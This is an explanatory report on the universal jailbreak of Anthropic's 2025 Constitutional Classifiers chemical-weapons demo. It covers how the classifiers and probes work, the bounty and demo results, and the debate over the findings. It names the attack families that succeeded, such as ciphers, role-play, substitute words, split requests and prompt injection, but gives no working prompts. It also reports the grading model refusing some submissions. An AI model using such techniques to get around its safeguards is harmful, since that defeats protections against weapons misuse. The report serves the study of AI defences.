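# Altynbek Ismailov and the universal jailbreak of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers demo

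## What was Anthropic's 2025 jailbreak challenge meant to test?

In February 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, named Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova as the first team to beat all eight levels of a public challenge with a "universal jailbreak". Little else about either of them is public.

The challenge was a response to jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a language model to give an answer its safeguards should prevent. Developers train models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help making a chemical weapon. Some jailbreaks use very long prompts, some ask the model to play a character, and some only change how the text looks. Researchers had described such attacks more than ten years earlier. Anthropic still knew of no fully robust deep-learning model in production, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), its post announcing the challenge.

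### Why universal jailbreaks

Mrinank Sharma, who led the work at Anthropic, distinguished jailbreaks that might get a model to swear from those that turn its safety mechanisms off completely (interview in SecurityInfoWatch, *Anthropic has a new way to protect large language models against jailbreaks*, 2025, reprinted from MIT Technology Review). His team built its defence against the second kind. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the announcement, defines a universal jailbreak as a prompting strategy that reliably gets past a model's safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a given domain and draws out highly detailed, specific harmful information. Anthropic applied this definition in the public challenge by requiring one strategy to work on all eight of its questions.

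The definition reflects a worry that a model could give an untrained person something like an expert's ability. Sharma and colleagues argued that this takes three things. The answers must be reliable, because a novice cannot tell when a scientific claim is wrong. The model must help with the vast majority of the questions that come up, because making a weapon takes many steps and a novice who gets help with only a few will get stuck on the others. And the help must be specific and accurate in its details, well beyond general knowledge. A universal jailbreak provides all three by effectively removing the model's safeguards, while a trick that yields a single answer helps the novice little.

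This reasoning applies only to novices. A trained chemist who lacked one step might benefit from a single good answer, but that would not count as a failure in a test for universal jailbreaks.

Anthropic also had a practical reason to care about universal jailbreaks. Its Responsible Scaling Policy commits it to stronger protections for more capable models. According to *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background create or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons would need a set of safeguards called ASL-3. In the policy, Anthropic committed to evaluating whether those safeguards were robust to persistent attempts at misuse. A working universal jailbreak would be an obvious way to fail that evaluation. Anthropic hoped its new filters would reduce the risk enough for it to deploy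 models past the CBRN threshold.

### How the filters worked

Sharma and colleagues tried to make a model better at refusing by fine-tuning it on attacks that had succeeded against it, but the improvement did not carry over reliably from one setting to another, such as from ordinary text to code. They therefore left Claude unchanged and added two classifiers, one to check its input and one to check its output. A classifier sorts text into categories, in this case harmful and harmless. These classifiers were themselves language models, retrained for that job.

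The classifiers are based on what Anthropic calls a constitution, a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. (Anthropic uses the same word for the principles that guide Claude's own behaviour.) In the announcement's example, recipes for mustard are allowed but recipes for mustard gas are not. The published list for chemical weapons forbids help with acquiring, producing and delivering the most tightly controlled chemicals, and help with evading the controls on them. The permitted side is much longer. It includes school chemistry, cleaning products, cooking, and very basic or vague information about chemical weapons. It also includes plainly criminal matters such as forging identity papers, because a filter for chemical weapons should leave those to Claude's ordinary training. The permitted list helps with security as well as convenience. Sharma and colleagues trained one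 set of classifiers without the examples generated from it, and found that including them improved robustness by over 40%, probably because they help a classifier distinguish permitted content from forbidden content.

To create the training data, the researchers use a version of Claude trained only to be helpful, not to refuse. It writes questions that span the categories on the list, then writes both harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model filters out any refusals. The researchers then multiply the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them, varying the instructions that precede them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes combining several of these methods. This step, called augmentation, is meant to teach the classifier to recognise a forbidden subject when it is presented in an unfamiliar way. To limit over-refusal, the blocking of harmless requests,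 the researchers also added harmless material from outside contractors. When a new kind of attack or a new danger appears, Anthropic can edit the list and quickly generate new data from it.

The input classifier checks the user's prompt for forbidden subjects. It also blocks attempts to agree on a code with the model, or to have the model disguise its reply so that nobody could understand it without seeing the prompt. It does this because the output classifier sees only the reply, and a reply in a private code may not look harmful.

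The output classifier has the harder job because chatbots show their answers as they write them. If the classifier checked only the finished text, the user would either have to wait for it or would already have read it. The classifier therefore gives a score after every token, the word or piece of a word that a model produces at each step. The score is a prediction of whether the complete reply would count as harmful, which the classifier is trained to make from the opening of a reply. Every cut-off point in a harmful reply is labelled "harmful", even if nothing bad has appeared yet, so the classifier learns to detect early signs that a reply will become harmful. The system stops the reply as soon as the score passes a set threshold.

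The system cannot reverse a decision to stop an answer, so the outcome depends on the highest score so far. A single false alarm early in a harmless answer is enough to end it. Training directly on this running maximum proved unstable because only the highest-scoring token then affected what the classifier learned. Sharma and colleagues therefore started with the separate score at each token and shifted gradually to the running maximum over the first three-quarters of training.

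The researchers later checked whether the system stops harmful replies soon enough. They took 10,000 outputs from jailbreak attempts, cut each blocked reply at the point where the output classifier would have halted it, and had a language model judge the text the user would already have seen. That text was harmful in 117 cases, or 1.17% of the attempts.

### The bounty on the prototype

Before opening anything to the public, Anthropic ran a closed bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for the weaknesses they find. Its 2024 call for applicants, *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The call described a universal jailbreak more loosely than the later definition did, as bypassing safety measures across a wide range of topics, and listed both cybersecurity and CBRN weapons among the areas of interest.

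The bounty ended up covering only CBRN weapons. Sharma and colleagues report 800 applications and 405 invitations, with Claude 3 Opus grading most applicants' answers for effort, skill and ethics. They count 183 people as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. Participants had to get a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden queries. To grade submissions, the researchers had an unguarded model answer each query, turned its answers into a checklist of key information, and used a language model to count how many items each submission contained. A submission qualified for payment if it scored at least half the unguarded model's average. Participants learned which of their answers had passed and, for most of the programme, could resubmit once, which is more help than a real attacker would get.

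Nobody found a universal jailbreak. None of the 113 reports got answers to all ten queries with even half the detail of an unguarded model's. No single report got answers to more than five queries with detail similar to an unguarded model's, and the most successful participant reached six across all their reports. Anthropic traced one apparent full success to a programming error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged the response.

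Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours attempting jailbreaks, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They based the estimate on usage logs, calibrated against the hours that 69 participants reported. The "over 3,000 hours" in Anthropic's publicity matches the low end of that interval. The researchers acknowledge that participants may have overstated their hours, which would inflate the whole range.

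The scores could overstate or understate how vulnerable the filter was. Many of the best reports exploited the scoring checklist more than they defeated the filter. Participants reworded a question until it was nearly innocent, or drew out very long answers that collected points through volume, and the researchers judged many of these texts much less useful than their scores implied. Participants also got paid once their answers reached half detail, so they had little reason to push further, and stronger attacks may have gone unfound.

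Sharma and colleagues also used the results to show why partial success matters less than it might seem. They considered a fifty-step process in which a novice with an unguarded model gets each step right 95% of the time. For the guarded model, they assumed the attacker did as well as the best participant, who got full detail on 60% of the steps and half detail on the rest, and that half detail brings success on a step only 50% of the time. The chance of success per step falls from 95% to 77%, but the chance of completing all fifty steps falls from about 8 in 100 to about 2 in a million, a reduction the researchers put at roughly five orders of magnitude. The calculation is crude, as they acknowledge, because it treats the steps as independent and equally hard, and real novices can ask again when something goes wrong. It still shows why universality matters, since an attacker who gets full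 detail on every step is back to a 95% chance on each.

The larger problem was that the prototype, though strong against attacks, refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. Alex Robey, a jailbreak researcher at Carnegie Mellon University who took part in the bounty, told SecurityInfoWatch's source that it often refused basic, non-malicious questions about biology and chemistry. A filter that restrictive is unusable as a product, so its strength is only limited evidence of how well a usable filter would resist attack.

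### The automated test of the improved version

The team therefore built a second version on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. It had a much longer permitted list, more training data and new thresholds, and it dealt only with chemical weapons. This time the attackers were programs. Sharma and colleagues combined known jailbreaking techniques, ideas from their own testing, and transformations such as ciphers and translation into a large collection of prompts, and kept aside 5,681 attempts that used techniques absent from the classifiers' training. The announcement gives the size of the test as 10,000 synthetic attacks and sets out the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without the classifiers:

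| Measure | Without classifiers | With classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak attempts that succeeded | 86% | 4.4% |
| Refusals on Claude.ai traffic | baseline | up 0.38 percentage points |
| Computing cost | baseline | up 23.7% |

The bar for a successful attack was fairly low, since an answer could count if it covered a quarter of the topics an unguarded model would, which makes the 4.4% success rate more impressive. No single technique in the collection got answers to all ten test questions.

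The rise in refusals was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, but most of those conversations had nothing to do with chemistry. When real users asked chemistry questions, the classifiers blocked 3.4% in addition to the 3.6% that Claude refused unaided. They also wrongly blocked 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. Working chemists were the people most likely to notice the filter. The computing cost, estimated from Anthropic's own prices, was also substantial for a company that serves millions of conversations. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) later wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that overhead and refusals had limited how practical the system was to deploy.

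### Why Anthropic opened a public demo

By early 2025, people had attacked a version that was too strict to release, but the nearly practical version had been tested with automated attacks. Those attacks used a fixed set of prompts, so they couldn't change approach after a refusal as a person can. Outside researchers already had ideas about how people would attack the system. Yuekang Li of the University of New South Wales, for example, told SecurityInfoWatch's source that a sufficiently capable model could converse in encrypted text that the filter would miss.

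In its announcement of 3 February 2025, Anthropic said it wanted to stress-test the system under real-world conditions, beyond the testing in the paper, and to gather data for improving it before using it on its production systems. Anthropic did not expect the system to block every jailbreak. Sharma described the real measure as "How much effort would it take to get one of these jailbreaks through?", reasoning that most people would give up if it took enough effort.

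The demo was to run for a week, until 10 February, and anyone could try it. Anthropic limited it to chemical weapons, although the technique can cover any subject for which someone writes a list. Anthropic did not explain the choice, but the improved classifiers in the paper already dealt with that subject. The demo had eight levels, each with one question. VentureBeat reported on the first day that the challenge was to beat all eight with one jailbreak.

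## What did Ismailov and Asanova achieve, and what were they paid?

Ismailov and Asanova won $20,000 for getting the guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer all eight of the demo's questions with what Anthropic judged to be a single jailbreaking strategy. Three other entrants also passed all eight levels, but Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks to be borderline universal and the other two not universal.

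### The week of the demo

The demo opened on 3 February 2025 with no prize. On the first day, a bug in its web interface let some people move through the levels without jailbreaking anything. VentureBeat named one of them as Pliny the Liberator, a prolific pseudonymous jailbreaker. The bug did not affect how well the classifiers worked.

Anthropic added prize money on 5 February. It offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. The prototype bounty had offered at most $15,000. Anthropic posted the full conditions on HackerOne, a platform where companies pay outside researchers for finding security flaws.

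Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout the demo because it wanted participants to search for weaknesses in one particular set. In normal use, it could have updated them as soon as it saw an attack succeed.

Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh days. The five days are only a rough measure of the system's strength, because there was no prize money for about two of them.

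Anthropic researcher Jan Leike was the first to announce publicly that someone had finished the demo. In a post on X dated 9 February, quoted by The Decoder (2025), he wrote that someone had broken through all eight levels after roughly 300,000 messages and 3,700 hours of collective effort, but that a universal jailbreak had "yet to be found". The person he meant was presumably Valen Tagliabue, whom Anthropic later credited as the first to finish.

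Ismailov and Asanova may have finished after Leike wrote his post, or they may have finished before it, when Anthropic had yet to decide whether their jailbreak was universal. Anthropic needed more than a passing grade on each level to decide that, and when the demo closed on 10 February it said it was still confirming results.

Anthropic published the results on 13 February without names, crediting the universal jailbreak to "one jailbreaker". On 18 February it added the winners' names, which showed that the jailbreak was the work of a team of two.

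### How the automated grader worked

Participants passed a level when an automated grader judged that the answer they had drawn out was detailed enough to count as harmful. The grader was Claude, prompted to check whether that answer had enough details in common with one from an internal model with no safeguards. A reply that touched on the subject without giving the substance was not supposed to pass. Anthropic did not publish how much overlap it required.

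Anthropic later reviewed the records and found that the grader had refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and 10% of those for question 4. This was probably because Claude, which did the grading, is trained to avoid the kind of material it was asked to read. Anthropic proposed rerunning the grader with a "helpful-only" model, one trained to help without refusing, and adding steps to decode answers that participants had made the demo's model disguise.

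Anthropic estimated that the improved procedure would have turned about 1% of the refusals on question 4 into passes, or about 0.1% of all submissions for that question. Across all eight questions, it would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of submissions. Anthropic did not break that figure down into answers wrongly failed and answers wrongly passed. In most of the affected cases, participants ran the grader again.

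An error would have mattered most to the two people who passed question 7 but not question 8. Anthropic corrected the faults and regraded their submissions itself, and the number of finishers remained four. Errors could also have affected the prizes, because both went to whoever was first and a refusal could delay a participant. Anthropic did not report checking whether this changed the order in which people finished. It probably didn't, because so few outcomes were affected, but the published figures don't rule it out.

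### How many people tried

Anthropic reported 339 participants. According to a footnote, it counted only people who passed at least one question, to see how the system performed against people with jailbreaking experience. Far more people tried the demo. The last row below shows the four finishers as a share of each total, counting Ismailov and Asanova as one participant, as Anthropic did.

| | Passed at least one question | Everyone who tried |
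|---|---|---|
| Users | 339 | 13,960 |
| Chats | over 300,000 | over 800,000 |
| Estimated hours | about 3,700 | over 10,000 |
| Share who passed all eight levels | 1.2% | 0.03% |

Neither share is a good estimate of how often a skilled attacker would succeed. The 1.2% covers only people who passed a question, which is evidence of experience but also what the demo was measuring. It leaves out skilled people who got stuck on the first question, so it makes the demo look easier than it was. The 0.03% makes the demo look harder than it was, because it includes thousands of people who barely tried. The 339 averaged about eleven hours and nearly 900 chats each, while everyone else averaged less than half an hour and about 37 chats.

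The count of 339 is slightly uncertain because Anthropic did not say whether it excluded people who advanced on the first day through the interface bug, without a jailbreak.

Very few of those who passed the first question got close to the end. Six people passed question 7, and four of them also passed question 8, the last one. Six people are too few to show whether the last question was easier than the others.

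### Why only one entry counted as universal

All four finishers got detailed answers to all eight questions. They differed in how much of one method they reused from question to question. The grader scored only the answers, not how participants had obtained them, so Anthropic had to examine the jailbreaks to compare them.

| Finisher | How Anthropic described the result |
|---|---|
| Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova | First to pass all eight levels with a universal jailbreak |
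| Valen Tagliabue | First to pass all eight levels |
| Hunter Senft-Grupp | Passed all eight levels with a borderline-universal jailbreak |
| Andres Aldana | Passed all eight levels |

Senft-Grupp's jailbreak passed the last question only by feeding the model parts of the answer. Anthropic called the jailbreak borderline because a novice, the kind of attacker the test was about, often couldn't supply those parts, and because a grader that looks for overlap with a reference answer may give credit for details that came from the attacker.

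The second reason was that some of the other questions required "nontrivial modifications" to the jailbreak. Any strategy needs some change between questions, if only to put in the new question, and Anthropic's wording implies that it tolerated minor changes, though it did not say which changes counted as nontrivial. An attacker who has to rework the prompt each time must repeat much of the work of finding a jailbreak, and success on one question is weaker evidence that the next attempt will succeed.

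Anthropic said only that the jailbreaks by the other two finishers, Tagliabue and Aldana, did not meet the criteria for universality in its contest guidelines. HackerOne reported the following month, in *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, that both had used several individual jailbreaks to get every question answered and had not found a single method that worked on all of them.

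HackerOne's account also describes a universal jailbreak as a way past the defences "with a single input", which is narrower than Anthropic's definition. Anthropic asked for a prompting strategy, which can involve several messages or a template that changes with the question. HackerOne's wording therefore doesn't show that Ismailov and Asanova had one fixed piece of text that worked for every question.

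Anthropic wrote that the pair had used "what we considered to be a universal jailbreak", but it did not publish their prompts or describe their method. Outsiders therefore cannot check how much the pair changed their prompts between questions, and have to rely on the company's judgement. That judgement is more credible because Anthropic was ruling on an attack on its own product, and would have looked better if it had called this entry borderline too.

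Anthropic listed the most successful techniques across the whole demo, including disguised text, role-play, harmless-looking substitute words and prompt injection (planting instructions in text given to the model). It did not say which participants used which techniques.

### The prize money

Anthropic said it would pay $55,000 in all. This included the two announced prizes, $20,000 for Ismailov and Asanova's universal jailbreak and $10,000 for Tagliabue, who finished first. The remaining $25,000 went to Senft-Grupp and Aldana, who had not qualified for either prize but whom Anthropic decided to pay in recognition of the effort involved. Anthropic did not publish their individual amounts. An even split would have given them $12,500 each, more than Tagliabue received, but Anthropic may have paid more for the borderline-universal jailbreak than for the other.

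HackerOne described the $10,000 prize as going to the first participant to pass all eight levels "with different jailbreaks". Anthropic's announcement did not include that condition, so under Anthropic's terms a team that finished first with a universal jailbreak could apparently have claimed both prizes, for a total of $30,000. The difference had no effect because Tagliabue finished before Ismailov and Asanova.

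The $20,000 was a single prize for the team. How the two divided it is not public.

For Anthropic the exercise was cheap. Spread over the 3,700 hours put in by people who passed at least one question, $55,000 comes to about $15 an hour. Spread over everyone's time, it is less than $6. Most participants worked for nothing, as is usual in contests that pay only for success. (These figures leave out the cost of running the demo and of the staff who reviewed the results.)

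### What is known about the pair

Anthropic's list of winners has Ismailov and Asanova on the same line, with their result. It does not include their employers, countries or professional backgrounds, or how they divided the work, so there is no basis for treating one as the jailbreak's creator and the other as an assistant.

In HackerOne's account of the challenge, Asanova, who appears under the username @saltyn, said it had "demonstrated the high return on investment for collaborative efforts". She also said that delivering safe and aligned language models was a significant challenge, partly because of the intricacies of the transformer, the neural-network design behind models such as Claude. In her view, as models get smarter, testing strategies can also evolve and stay ahead of the risks. She did not explain how the jailbreak worked or how long it had taken to find.

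HackerOne's account does not name Ismailov. He does not appear to have published a technical description of the jailbreak or a statement about the challenge, and Asanova's comment is not evidence of his opinion. Profiles and publications under the name Altynbek Ismailov may belong to other people, and Anthropic's credit line gives no details that would help identify which are his.

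## What did the result show about safeguards against misuse?

The result showed that people could beat the classifiers, and it gave some support to the claim that doing so took a lot of effort. It did not show whether the answers would have helped anyone make a chemical weapon, because nobody tested them for that.

### How people read the result

On the bluntest reading, the filters had failed. The Decoder reported that within six days someone had managed to "bypass all the security mechanisms" protecting Anthropic's model. That was true of the demo, where four entries had got past both the classifiers and Claude's own training on all eight questions by the time it closed.

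In his post of 9 February, Leike pointed out that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly newsletter, *AI #102* (2025), Leike's theory was that most people would get annoyed and give up if they had to break each question separately. Anthropic's results, published four days after Leike's post, weakened this defence because Ismailov and Asanova had a method that spared them much of the separate work.

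Anthropic wrote that the demo had shown that the classifiers "can help mitigate these risks, especially if combined with other methods", referring to the risks from CBRN weapons. This claim goes further than the demo's evidence. No comparison group attacked the same questions without the classifiers, so we can't tell how much of the difficulty came from them. The earlier automated test is better evidence because it compared Claude with and without the classifiers. Anthropic cited that test's results again in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* (2026), where it judged that the first version had "worked quite well".

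The demo gives more support to the case for using other defences alongside the classifiers. Sharma and colleagues had not expected any single classifier to be enough. They described their system as a "swiss-cheese" model, in which each layer misses some attacks but the next should catch them. In the demo, some attacks got past every layer. Several of the most successful used ciphers and encodings to get around the output classifier, and the input classifier, which was supposed to catch such codes, missed them too. Anthropic had recommended adding other defences even before the demo, because someone might invent a technique that the classifiers could not handle.

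### How the demo differed from a real attack

Anthropic gave two reasons why its demo was easier to break than a deployed product would be.

The demo's automated grader told participants whether an answer was good enough, so they could adjust their approach and try again. Without a grader, a novice trying to make a weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out whether they worked, which is much slower and harder. The lack of a grader would matter less to a trained chemist, who can often judge an answer by reading it.

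Anthropic's other reason was that it left the classifiers unchanged all week. In a real product, it could investigate users who repeatedly set off the classifiers and update the classifiers if it found a weakness, so a jailbreak might stop working soon after someone found it. But Anthropic would have to notice the jailbreak first. An attacker who is still experimenting will probably set off the classifiers many times, which gives the company something to investigate, but a finished jailbreak may not set them off at all.

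Anthropic also gave the demo's participants good reasons to report what they found, by offering prizes and a form for reporting successes. A criminal would keep a working method secret, and so might some people who mean no harm. Janus, a pseudonymous commentator on language models whom Mowshowitz quotes, declined to take part partly because they were not comfortable giving Anthropic the kind of jailbreak they would use. The Decoder expected universal jailbreaks to become more valuable as models become more capable, which would give people more reason to keep or sell them.

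A real attacker may also have more time. All four participants who finished the week-long demo did so in its last two days. Others might have finished if it had stayed open, but a week of data is too little to tell how many.

A real attacker can also use faults outside the classifiers. Mowshowitz thought that getting through the levels with the help of the interface bug "in many ways also counts", although he accepted that Anthropic was testing something else. Sharma and colleagues had already concluded from the programming error in their bounty that developers need to attack the surrounding software as well as the classifiers. The demo's result applies only to the classifiers, and a product's safety also depends on the rest of the system.

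### How much effort it took

The figure of 3,700 hours is an estimate of the time that all 339 counted participants spent. Anthropic did not publish how long Ismailov and Asanova took. The demo was open for about seven days, so even without sleeping, the two could not have spent more than about 340 hours on it, less than a tenth of the total. The 3,700 hours therefore measure how much searching a crowd did before one entry succeeded, and a skilled team might need far less time.

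Finding a successful attack still took a lot of searching. There is also some evidence that attackers could not simply reuse well-known methods. VentureBeat reported that established universal jailbreaks were "notably absent" from the successful attacks on the prototype. One of the absent methods was many-shot jailbreaking, which fills a very long prompt with sample exchanges for the model to imitate.

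Some experienced people did not make a serious attempt. The demo opened without a prize, and TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system* (2025) quoted a Twitter user who accused the company of "having the community do your work for you with no reward". Anthropic had said that public testing served an important safety purpose. It announced prizes two days later without mentioning the complaint. By then Pliny the Liberator, who had reached the end through the interface bug, had lost interest in starting again, according to Mowshowitz. Pliny offered to break the levels on a live stream if Anthropic would make everything open source. If people like Pliny and Janus had competed from the start, the classifiers might have fallen sooner.

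### Was the demo's system weaker than the prototype?

Participants found no universal jailbreak in the earlier bounty and one in the demo. These numbers are too small to conclude that Anthropic weakened its filters to make them practical.

A rough calculation made for this report, not by Anthropic, assumes that the two systems were equally hard to break and that people find universal jailbreaks at random, at a steady rate of one per 3,700 hours, as in the demo. The bounty's estimated 4,720 hours would then have produced an average of 4,720 ÷ 3,700, or about 1.28, universal jailbreaks. The chance of seeing none would have been e^−1.28, or about 28%. The table shows how this chance changes with the assumptions.

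| Assumption | Chance of finding none in the bounty |
|---|---|
| Central estimate of the bounty's hours (4,720) | 28% |
| Low end of the 90% interval (3,242) | 42% |
| High end of the 90% interval (7,417) | 13% |
| Central estimate, counting Senft-Grupp's borderline jailbreak as a second success | 8% |
| Central estimate, using the 10,000 hours of everyone who tried the demo | 62% |

None of these chances is small enough to rule out that the two systems were equally robust. Even the 8%, which depends on overruling Anthropic's judgement about the borderline entry, is only weak evidence that the newer demo system was easier to break than the prototype. But the calculation doesn't show that they were equally robust, either. A single success is a poor basis for estimating a rate, and the same results would fit a demo system twice as easy to break as the prototype.

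The two tests also differed in ways that this kind of calculation cannot correct for. The prototype was too strict to deploy, while the demo's classifiers had to be usable. The questions were different. Demo participants could keep trying with the grader's help, but bounty participants could usually resubmit an answer only once. The bounty also paid for partial success, while the demo's prizes went only to people who passed all eight levels. Both hour totals are estimates.

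The assumption of a steady rate is also doubtful. The four finishers succeeded late in the week, which suggests that people learned as they went or worked harder once there was money to win. In either case, an hour at the end of the week achieved more than an hour at the beginning, so a rate averaged over the week would underestimate what attackers could do with more time.

### What about partial jailbreaks?

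On the day the demo opened, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) wrote on his blog that he was disappointed Anthropic had asked only for a universal jailbreak. He thought a jailbreak that worked on some of the questions would still have revealed "concerning gaps" in the protection.

By that standard, the safeguards failed often, since each of the 339 counted participants had apparently passed at least one question. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that bounty participants extracted some harmful information.

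The answer to Willison is the paper's argument that a novice who gets help with only some of the steps will get stuck. That is a good reason to worry most about universal jailbreaks, but a weaker reason to dismiss the others. The argument depends on what Sharma and colleagues believe a novice would need, and they tested the model's answers, not what novices could do with them. Someone with some expertise might need only a few detailed answers, and could check them and fill in the rest.

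Tagliabue and Aldana had no universal jailbreak, but they got detailed answers to all eight of the demo's questions, as Ismailov and Asanova did with theirs. If there had been a ninth question, Ismailov and Asanova could probably have reused their method, while Tagliabue and Aldana might have had to find another jailbreak. Universality is therefore largely a measure of how little extra work an attacker needs to get the next answer.

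Leike's argument that most people will give up depends on individual jailbreaks staying tedious to produce. Mowshowitz asked what would happen if an AI could produce them. Sharma and colleagues' definition partly covers this case, because it allows a universal jailbreak to be an automated program that reliably gets past the safeguards on one question after another, even if it uses a different prompt each time. But such a program would also remove the tedium that Leike expects to put people off.

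Janus was harsher, arguing that researchers can narrow a problem enough to feel they are making progress while "mattering little to the real world". Mowshowitz agreed that the challenge looked suspiciously like this, but still thought universal jailbreaks were worth preventing, as long as nobody took success at that as proof that the defences would hold. Janus conceded that the threat Anthropic had in mind "isn't that stupid", and hoped the company would manage to block the jailbreaks people submitted.

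The dispute continued after the demo ended. In June 2026, Willison noted that Anthropic was still claiming nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Claude Mythos, a much later model. Later that year, Anthropic published a draft framework for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which allows finer distinctions than whether a jailbreak is universal.

### Would the answers have helped anyone make a weapon?

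The demo did not test whether the winning answers would help someone make a weapon. The grader compared each answer with an unguarded model's, so an answer that repeated that model's chemistry mistakes could still pass. Anthropic did not report asking chemists to check the winning answers, and following the instructions to see whether they worked would have been dangerous and probably illegal. A pass therefore showed only that the safeguards had failed to block what the model could provide.

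Anthropic did not claim that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was capable enough to pose a serious CBRN risk. Sharma and colleagues wrote that stopping universal jailbreaks would reduce the risk from CBRN weapons "once these risks become substantial", implying that they were preparing for later models. Anthropic had not yet put the classifiers on its production systems at the time of the demo. Anyone who wanted chemical-weapons information from Claude could have attacked the ordinary version, where most of the automated jailbreak attempts had succeeded. The winning jailbreak therefore gave attackers little that they could not get more easily elsewhere, though it was valuable evidence about the classifiers.

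Willison put the demo's first question to R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, without any jailbreak, and R1 answered confidently with a disclaimer about the dangers. This was only one question, and Willison did not check whether the answer was correct. Still, the result suggests a limit to what even an unbreakable filter on Claude could achieve, because an attacker whom Claude refuses can also turn to any equally capable model with weaker safeguards.

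## Have later safeguards held up better?

Later safeguards have probably held up better, although the evidence is weaker than Anthropic has suggested in its announcements. Attackers found fewer serious jailbreaks per attempt in newer versions of the classifiers than in the older design, and the newest version costs far less to run. Expert testers have still found universal jailbreaks for some later versions. Since mid-2026, much of the public argument has been about hacking rather than chemical weapons.

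### The bounties after the demo

After the demo, Anthropic went back to invite-only testing. Its next bug bounty, which ran until 18 May 2025, tested an updated version of the classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak that could extract CBRN information (Anthropic, 2025), $5,000 more than Ismailov and Asanova had won.

The bounty was part of Anthropic's preparation for its ASL-3 deployment standard. According to its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic deployed the model with ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would give the kind of help with weapons that requires them. On 22 May 2025, Anthropic moved the bounty's participants to a new programme that tested the classifiers on Opus 4.

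The bounty later became permanent. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak. Applicants fill out a form, and Anthropic invites those it accepts to join on HackerOne. Participants get free access to the company's most advanced model, with the same classifiers that protect it in public use. They must get it to answer a set of questions about biological threats, whereas the demo's questions were about chemical weapons.

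Participants also sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may not describe a jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it. This helps keep working methods away from criminals, but it also means outsiders mostly depend on Anthropic to learn how often people succeed.

### Why the filters now read prompts and answers together

Neither of the two original classifiers judged a prompt and its answer together. In a paper Anthropic published in January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues described two kinds of attack that exploited this. Some attackers broke up a forbidden request so the input classifier missed it. Others got the model to disguise its answer, sometimes so that nobody could recognise it as harmful without seeing the prompt.

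Their solution was the exchange classifier, which evaluates an answer together with the prompt that produced it. It processes the prompt first, then checks the answer in batches of tokens as the model writes it. The researchers did not need a new training method, because their ordinary input classifier also worked well when it went on to process the answer. The exchange classifier took about 50% more compute to run than the older pair because a larger model now processed the answers.

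The researchers had people attack both systems in a bounty with eight CBRN questions, graded the same way as the first bounty. An attack counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if the resulting answers to more than five of the eight questions scored at least half as high as the unguarded model's.

Participants found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older system and two in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier, less than half the rate per query. Four of the 13 were universal jailbreaks, which their finders estimated took an average of 27 hours each to discover. The one universal jailbreak found in the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

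The four universal jailbreaks suggest that the February 2025 result was not a fluke. The average of 27 hours is a better guide to what a skilled attacker needs than the thousands of hours the demo's participants spent in total. But it leaves out people who spent as long and found nothing.

The vulnerability counts are too small to show by themselves that the exchange classifier was better. At the older system's rate, 226,000 queries would produce about 4.2 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with a 21% chance of two or fewer. This calculation is not in the paper. The older rate is itself uncertain, and allowing for that raises the chance to about 25%.

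The two systems also guarded different models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4. The researchers did not think this mattered much, because earlier work had found that a system's robustness depends mainly on its classifiers.

### How Anthropic made the filters cheaper

The researchers first reduced the compute needed by using two exchange classifiers in sequence. A small one read all the traffic and passed about 10% of it to a larger, more accurate one. Only the larger classifier could block an answer, so the small one could be overcautious without annoying users. This system used less than a fifth as much compute as the single exchange classifier, though some of the saving came from newer models and more efficient software.

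The researchers then replaced the small classifier with a probe, which reads the guarded model's internal activations. These are the numbers that a model computes at each layer as it processes text. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

p(harmful) = σ(w · a + b)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of Gemma 3, an openly available Google model. A probe on all the layers of its 27-billion-parameter version would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

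Training the probe was harder because each label covered a whole exchange, but the probe had to score the exchange before it ended. A harmful exchange and a harmless one can begin with the same words. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% for that shared opening, even though nothing in it was harmful yet.

To deal with this, the researchers averaged the probe's output over 16 tokens, so that a single odd word would not set it off. They also gave the most weight in training to the points where the probe was most confident of harm. Training then did not penalize the probe for treating a harmless opening as harmless, but penalized it heavily for a confident false alarm.

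On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human attacks, the probe did almost as well as a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. The two worked better together than either alone, because they tended to make different mistakes. However, the probe was more likely to flag harmless scientific requests. The test also used a fixed set of attacks, so it couldn't measure how well the probe would work against people adapting to it.

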